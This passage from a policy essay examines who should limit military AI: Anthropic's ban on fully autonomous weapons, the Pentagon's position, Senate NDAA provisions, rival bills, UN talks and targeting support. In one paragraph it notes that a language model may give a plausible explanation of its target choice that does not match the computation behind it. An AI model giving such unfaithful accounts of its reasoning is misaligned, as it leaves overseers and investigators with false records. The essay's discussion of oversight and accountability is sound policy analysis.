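A developer would struggle, though, to justify keeping a ban for lack of reliability after its model had met a threshold the developer had helped to choose. Amodei told CBS that Anthropic was "not categorically against" fully autonomous weapons and had two concerns, reliability and oversight. If the Pentagon spent years and a lot of money on reliability and Anthropic then raised oversight, the Pentagon could fairly feel misled. Anthropic would need to say at the start what oversight it wanted, in terms that somebody can check. It might ask for a limit on the number of drones under one officer, or for a record of every attack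 that outside investigators could inspect.

A pass would also justify only a narrow permission. If version 3 of a model passes in a drone that searches open farmland for radars, in daylight and for no more than 20 minutes at a time, the developer should allow that use. It would have no duty to allow the same drone over a town, or version 4 before it had been through the sealed tests. The contract could list the approved combinations in an annex that grows as new results come in. This would partly answer Michael's complaint that he couldn't predict every exception he would need over 20 years, because he would only have to propose the next weapon. This process would still be too slow for a threat that appeared in the middle of a war, so the parties would have to agree in advance on an interim rule, perhaps one limited to defending bases against drones and missiles.

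In return, the Pentagon should agree that if the model failed the sealed tests, the department would not use it for that weapon until a later version passed, even if a senior official was prepared to accept the risk. The Pentagon would probably refuse to make the same promise about other suppliers' models, but it could run the tests on those models before using them for the weapon.

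## Who should set the limits: developers, the military or legislators?

A developer and the Pentagon could agree on every test result and still disagree about how many mistaken strikes are tolerable, or whether a machine should ever choose to kill a person. It therefore matters who has the authority to decide. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon both claimed a say in those decisions, while Congress, which can overrule both, was still drafting its rules.

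### The developer's claim

Developers know more than anyone else about how their models fail. That is a good reason for them to warn customers, but it doesn't obviously entitle them to decide for customers. A tyre maker can say that its tyres become unsafe above 200 kilometres an hour, but the police still decide whether a chase is worth the risk. Anthropic knows more than any officer about Claude's errors, but far less about how many buses use the road near an enemy radar or what will happen to nearby troops if the radar survives.

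The right to refuse is a better argument for developers' limits because it doesn't depend on expertise. People may decline to build what they think is wrong, and so may a company they run. Their refusal doesn't restrict anyone else as long as the customer can use another supplier. Early in 2026 the Pentagon couldn't easily switch, because Claude was the only frontier model on its classified networks, so Anthropic's terms worked almost like a rule for the whole department. By May, eight companies had agreements for those networks, and Anthropic's terms limited only the use of Claude. The complaint that nobody elected Anthropic's managers is therefore much stronger when Anthropic is the only supplier than when it is one of several.

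Representative Sam Liccardo tried to protect this right to refuse by proposing a change to the Defense Production Act. It would have barred federal agencies from punishing a technology company for restricting the use of its products in order to make Americans safer. The proposal failed along party lines in March, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026).

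Developers can also set limits before legislators do. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare applied to Claude Gov from March 2025, 15 months before a Senate committee approved its own rules. But a company can remove a limit as quickly as it adds one, and OpenAI and Google have both removed their general bans. The public has no vote on such changes and usually can't read the contracts.

Suppose another developer's owner sympathises with a hostile state, and the company's terms forbid using its model to defend a particular ally. Many people who support Anthropic's limits would find this outrageous. If so, they support Anthropic because they agree with its limits, not because they think developers in general should set them.

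A principle that treats both companies alike would have to govern how a developer sets a limit. It could require the developer to declare the limit before the military depends on the product, word it clearly, keep it fixed for an agreed period and give long notice of any change. Commanders could then plan around the limit as they plan around the range of a missile. Anthropic declared its limits openly, but it didn't define "entirely" clearly enough for an officer to know what the limits covered. The hostile owner could also meet all these conditions. The military should then buy from someone else, which it can do only if it learns of the limit in time.

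### The Pentagon's claim

Voters elect the president, who appoints the secretary of defense with the Senate's consent, and officers must obey lawful orders from both. An officer who orders an unlawful strike can go to prison, but Amodei can't be court-martialed or voted out. The Defense Department also has access to the intelligence and must answer for soldiers who die because a weapon didn't fire. These are strong reasons to leave wartime decisions to the armed forces and not to require officers to get a supplier's permission to shoot.

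Those reasons are weaker when it comes to letting the department write the general rules as well. The executive wrote Directive 3000.09, interprets it and grants waivers from it, and in June Trump ordered a revision. None of this needed a vote in Congress. Accountability also means less when voters can't see what happened. Press reports cited in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) indicate that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab, but the public can't check this against the Pentagon's findings, which are unpublished.

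An "any lawful use" clause has a similar weakness, because it is only as strict as the law, and no US statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The department's supporters can fairly reply that Congress should change the law. A statute would apply to every model the department uses, including xAI's and any open-weight model it runs itself, while a developer's restriction applies only to that developer's product.

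### What the Senate committee approved

Congress makes many of its rules for the military in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which authorises defence spending. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe it as one of the few bills Congress has to pass each year. The act for 2026 gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major ones, but set no performance thresholds. It counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so the requirement might not cover a targeting program that forty officers use at one headquarters.

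The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the 2027 act, which it finished on June 10. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes most of the provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and personnel must exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.
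- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control, and the system must give them adequate monitoring data.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.
- The senior review in Directive 3000.09 becomes law, along with criteria for testing. The Pentagon's testing office must ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
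- The department must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The draft therefore covers both of Anthropic's concerns, weapons and surveillance, though Liang finds its surveillance protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

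The draft does not ban fully autonomous weapons. It forbids lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and "appropriate" is a flexible word that the Pentagon already interprets for itself. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The main change is that a future secretary could no longer drop the review by signing a new directive. Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft doesn't mention the existing waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

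The requirement for manual control could matter more than the general language about judgment. A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive commands. If an operator must be able to take control throughout the flight, the drone wouldn't be allowed to pick a new target after jamming begins, and the law would come close to Anthropic's limit. If the drone only has to accept commands while its link works, the requirement would change little. The final text should specify which Congress means, because jamming is a main reason for giving drones autonomy.

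Recording a system's "logic" will also be difficult with a language model. The model can write a plausible explanation for its choice of target, but the explanation may not match the computation that produced the choice. A record of the reports the model received, its exact version and its output would be more reliable evidence.

### The rival bills

The committee based its text largely on a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it. Senators had introduced several other bills since March. Just Security compares them, and MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* gives more detail on three.

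| Bill | Sponsors in the Senate | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Certification and testing throughout a system's life; categories of AI according to how much human judgment is needed to reduce risks to life |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Design, testing and training that help commanders understand a weapon and the setting in which it operates |
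| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | A designated commander with final authority over each use of force; records of target selection; tests with a realistic civilian presence; protection for whistleblowers |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | No lethal strike by an autonomous weapon without human authorisation; no AI launch of nuclear weapons |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions"; human review of uncertain outputs; no AI targeting of nuclear weapons |
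| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | A study of how AI affects soldiers' skills and performance |

Elissa Slotkin's bill is the closest to Anthropic's limit on weapons. It also comes closest to setting a numerical standard, because it would require AI systems that use force to show error rates no higher than those of trained human operators. Maven would have failed this standard in its early tests, when it was much less accurate than human analysts. Its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, so the result would depend heavily on the test conditions. The standard also sets no absolute limit on errors. If hurried officers choose the wrong object in 6 percent of cases, a machine that does the same would pass.

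Adam Schiff's bill also covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as a missile that steers itself to a radar an officer has picked. It would give personnel confidential and anonymous ways to report misuse of AI, which could reveal breaches that a developer cannot see, provided the staff who receive the reports are independent enough to act on them. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* expressly counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, which would settle the argument over whether a gun is autonomous when a sailor supervises it.

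The House text leaves much more to the Pentagon. The department would have a year after enactment to update its policy on autonomous weapons, with procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* also lists a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for putting new models into service quickly. Naming the responsible commander would help after a mistaken strike, but the department would decide what that commander has to check beforehand.

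### A bill that may lapse

The House passed its version on July 22, though published counts of the vote differ. The Senate had failed to begin debate eight days earlier, when a 50 to 46 vote fell short of the 60 needed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the overall funding level. The provisions on autonomous weapons were therefore held up by a dispute that had little to do with them.

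Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that committee staff were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November, and no final text seems to have appeared by early December. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects the act and defence spending to "get resolved at the same time". Stopgap funding runs out on December 11. If Congress doesn't enact the act before January 3, 2027, both bills expire.

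Expiry might only delay the Senate's rules. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the committee based its text, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee. He could bring back the same provisions or stricter ones, but a Republican president would still have to sign them. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, wants to examine contracts awarded to private companies, so legislators may at least be able to read the AI suppliers' terms.

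The delay illustrates the usual objection to leaving limits to legislators, that weapons and policies change while Congress debates. On December 2, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on new deadlines for the command that Hegseth announced in September. The Senate draft would authorise a similar command, but the president can create one without the bill if he notifies Congress within 60 days. Congress would still have some leverage. National Law Review notes that the Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander, and that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

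Basumallik and colleagues suggest that strict rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to update them. This is a reasonable precaution against rules that technology has made outdated, but a deadlocked Congress could let a useful safeguard lapse by accident. Events in 2026 show how easily that might happen. Congress could instead make the requirement for independent review permanent and set expiry dates only for the technical details.

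### The talks in Geneva

An American statute would not bind Russia or China. States have discussed international rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's November 2026 review conference, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

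Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stronger limits by dragging out the talks. It also lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, although Ukraine has stronger military reasons than most to want autonomous drones.

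China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they were running. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict very little.

On November 21 the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegates chose the word "develop" because some objected to "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the International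 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the decision a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN committee had backed negotiations the month before.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A drone that searches a valley for radars could be lawful under the ICRC's proposal, with limits on where and how long it flies, but Anthropic would refuse to supply it. The ICRC's proposal and Anthropic's terms would both prohibit a sentry gun that shoots people.

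States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia have joined neither treaty, and both would probably stay out of this one. It might still discourage their allies from buying or hosting the weapons.

### Does restraint help rivals?

If one country refuses to use AI for a task, its enemies may still do so. Similarly, if one developer refuses a task, a less cautious one may take it, and this has largely happened. In a lawsuit against xAI, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration in June that a government version of Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" in the war with Iran. The declaration, quoted by Just Security, shows that the Pentagon had a second model for targeting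 support within months. Anthropic also allowed targeting support, so the declaration doesn't show that xAI did anything Anthropic had refused.

Common Dreams published a warning that companies will take on risky weapons work for profit and from fear of being left behind. Legislation addresses this better than any one company's policy because it binds all suppliers at once, so a cautious developer loses nothing to its domestic competitors.

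Rivalry between states is harder to regulate. Hegseth argued in September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Straits Times report on his speech, adds that drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That is a good reason to buy cheap drones, but it does little to justify letting them choose their own targets, since people can select targets and fly drones remotely.

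Jamming strengthens the argument. Suppose an army sends 100 drones into the valley, jamming cuts the link to 60, and 80 percent of the other 40 hit a radar under human direction, for 32 hits. If the 60 jammed drones may choose their own targets, and half of them hit a radar while 5 percent hit something harmless, the army gains 30 hits and makes three mistaken strikes. A rule against this would prevent almost half of the 62 possible hits.

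In this example, officers can reduce the disadvantage of waiting for a person by assigning each drone a particular radar before take-off. The drone may then attack that radar even after it loses its link, and only radars that have moved escape. Neither the developers' known terms nor Directive 3000.09 forbids this. Anthropic had offered an exception for missile defence, where waiting for a person would do the most harm.

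An adversary's recklessness also doesn't make an unreliable weapon useful. A drone that attacks farm vehicles wastes its warhead and may also attack the army's own lorries. If the other side gains an advantage from weapons that work, this argument fails, and a developer or legislature would have to decide whether the remaining moral objection justifies the military loss. Slotkin says the United States "must win the AI race against China" and thinks her limits are compatible with winning. She is probably right about nuclear launch decisions, where a few extra minutes for human judgment are worth far more than speed, but a strict ban on autonomous attacks could put an army at a substantial disadvantage at the front.

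A treaty could in principle ensure that neither side gives up something the other keeps. It would be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for approval and one that attacks by itself may differ only in a software setting. Inspectors could count missiles in a silo but would learn little from counting drones. States might first accept measures that are easier to verify, such as keeping records that investigators can examine after an attack.

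### Are the developers' limits too narrow?

The declaration about Grok describes an average of about one target every three minutes for four days. Anthropic's terms would have allowed its model to do the same work, provided a person approved each strike. Many critics consider this the real failure of the developers' limits, which permit the AI-assisted killing already under way and forbid weapons that hardly anyone has yet asked the developers to supply.

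Just Security's comparison of the bills makes a moderate version of this criticism, pointing out that military AI can harm civilians through flawed target lists, hurried reviews and mass surveillance as well as through autonomous weapons. Another Just Security article complains that the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic produced almost no discussion of what military AI should protect, and that tools to strengthen civilian protection remain underfunded. In April a human rights expert quoted in *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* (2026) argued that "a sole focus on achieving maximum lethality is inherently incompatible with civilian protection".

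The critics are right that a model too unreliable to choose targets is also a risky adviser to a hurried officer. But they disagree about the remedy, and each proposal has difficulties.

A developer could ban targeting support altogether. Its staff would no longer contribute to such strikes, but the ban would also rule out useful work, such as comparing satellite images to find a school inside an old naval compound. The military would probably buy the service from another supplier. Alternatively, a developer could permit targeting support only if reviewers have enough time and an independent source, but it couldn't check whether reviewers had either. It would also be telling commanders how to run a headquarters, so the objection about unelected companies would be much stronger than it is against a ban on one type of weapon.

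Legislators have a better claim to write rules of this kind, but Just Security finds that most of the 2026 bills don't specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs, or at which steps human judgment matters most. Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain outputs to a person for further review, and Schiff's would make operators assess whether outputs comply with the law. Neither would prevent a headquarters from giving its reviewers 300 targets a day. A law could require commanders to set a maximum number of targets per reviewer, publish how they set it where secrecy allows, and report to Congress whenever they exceed it.

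Some critics think technology companies should not help to kill people at all, so they would object even to a careful review, and no limit on autonomy can satisfy them. A developer that agreed with them would have to give up targeting work entirely, much as Google once promised to do.
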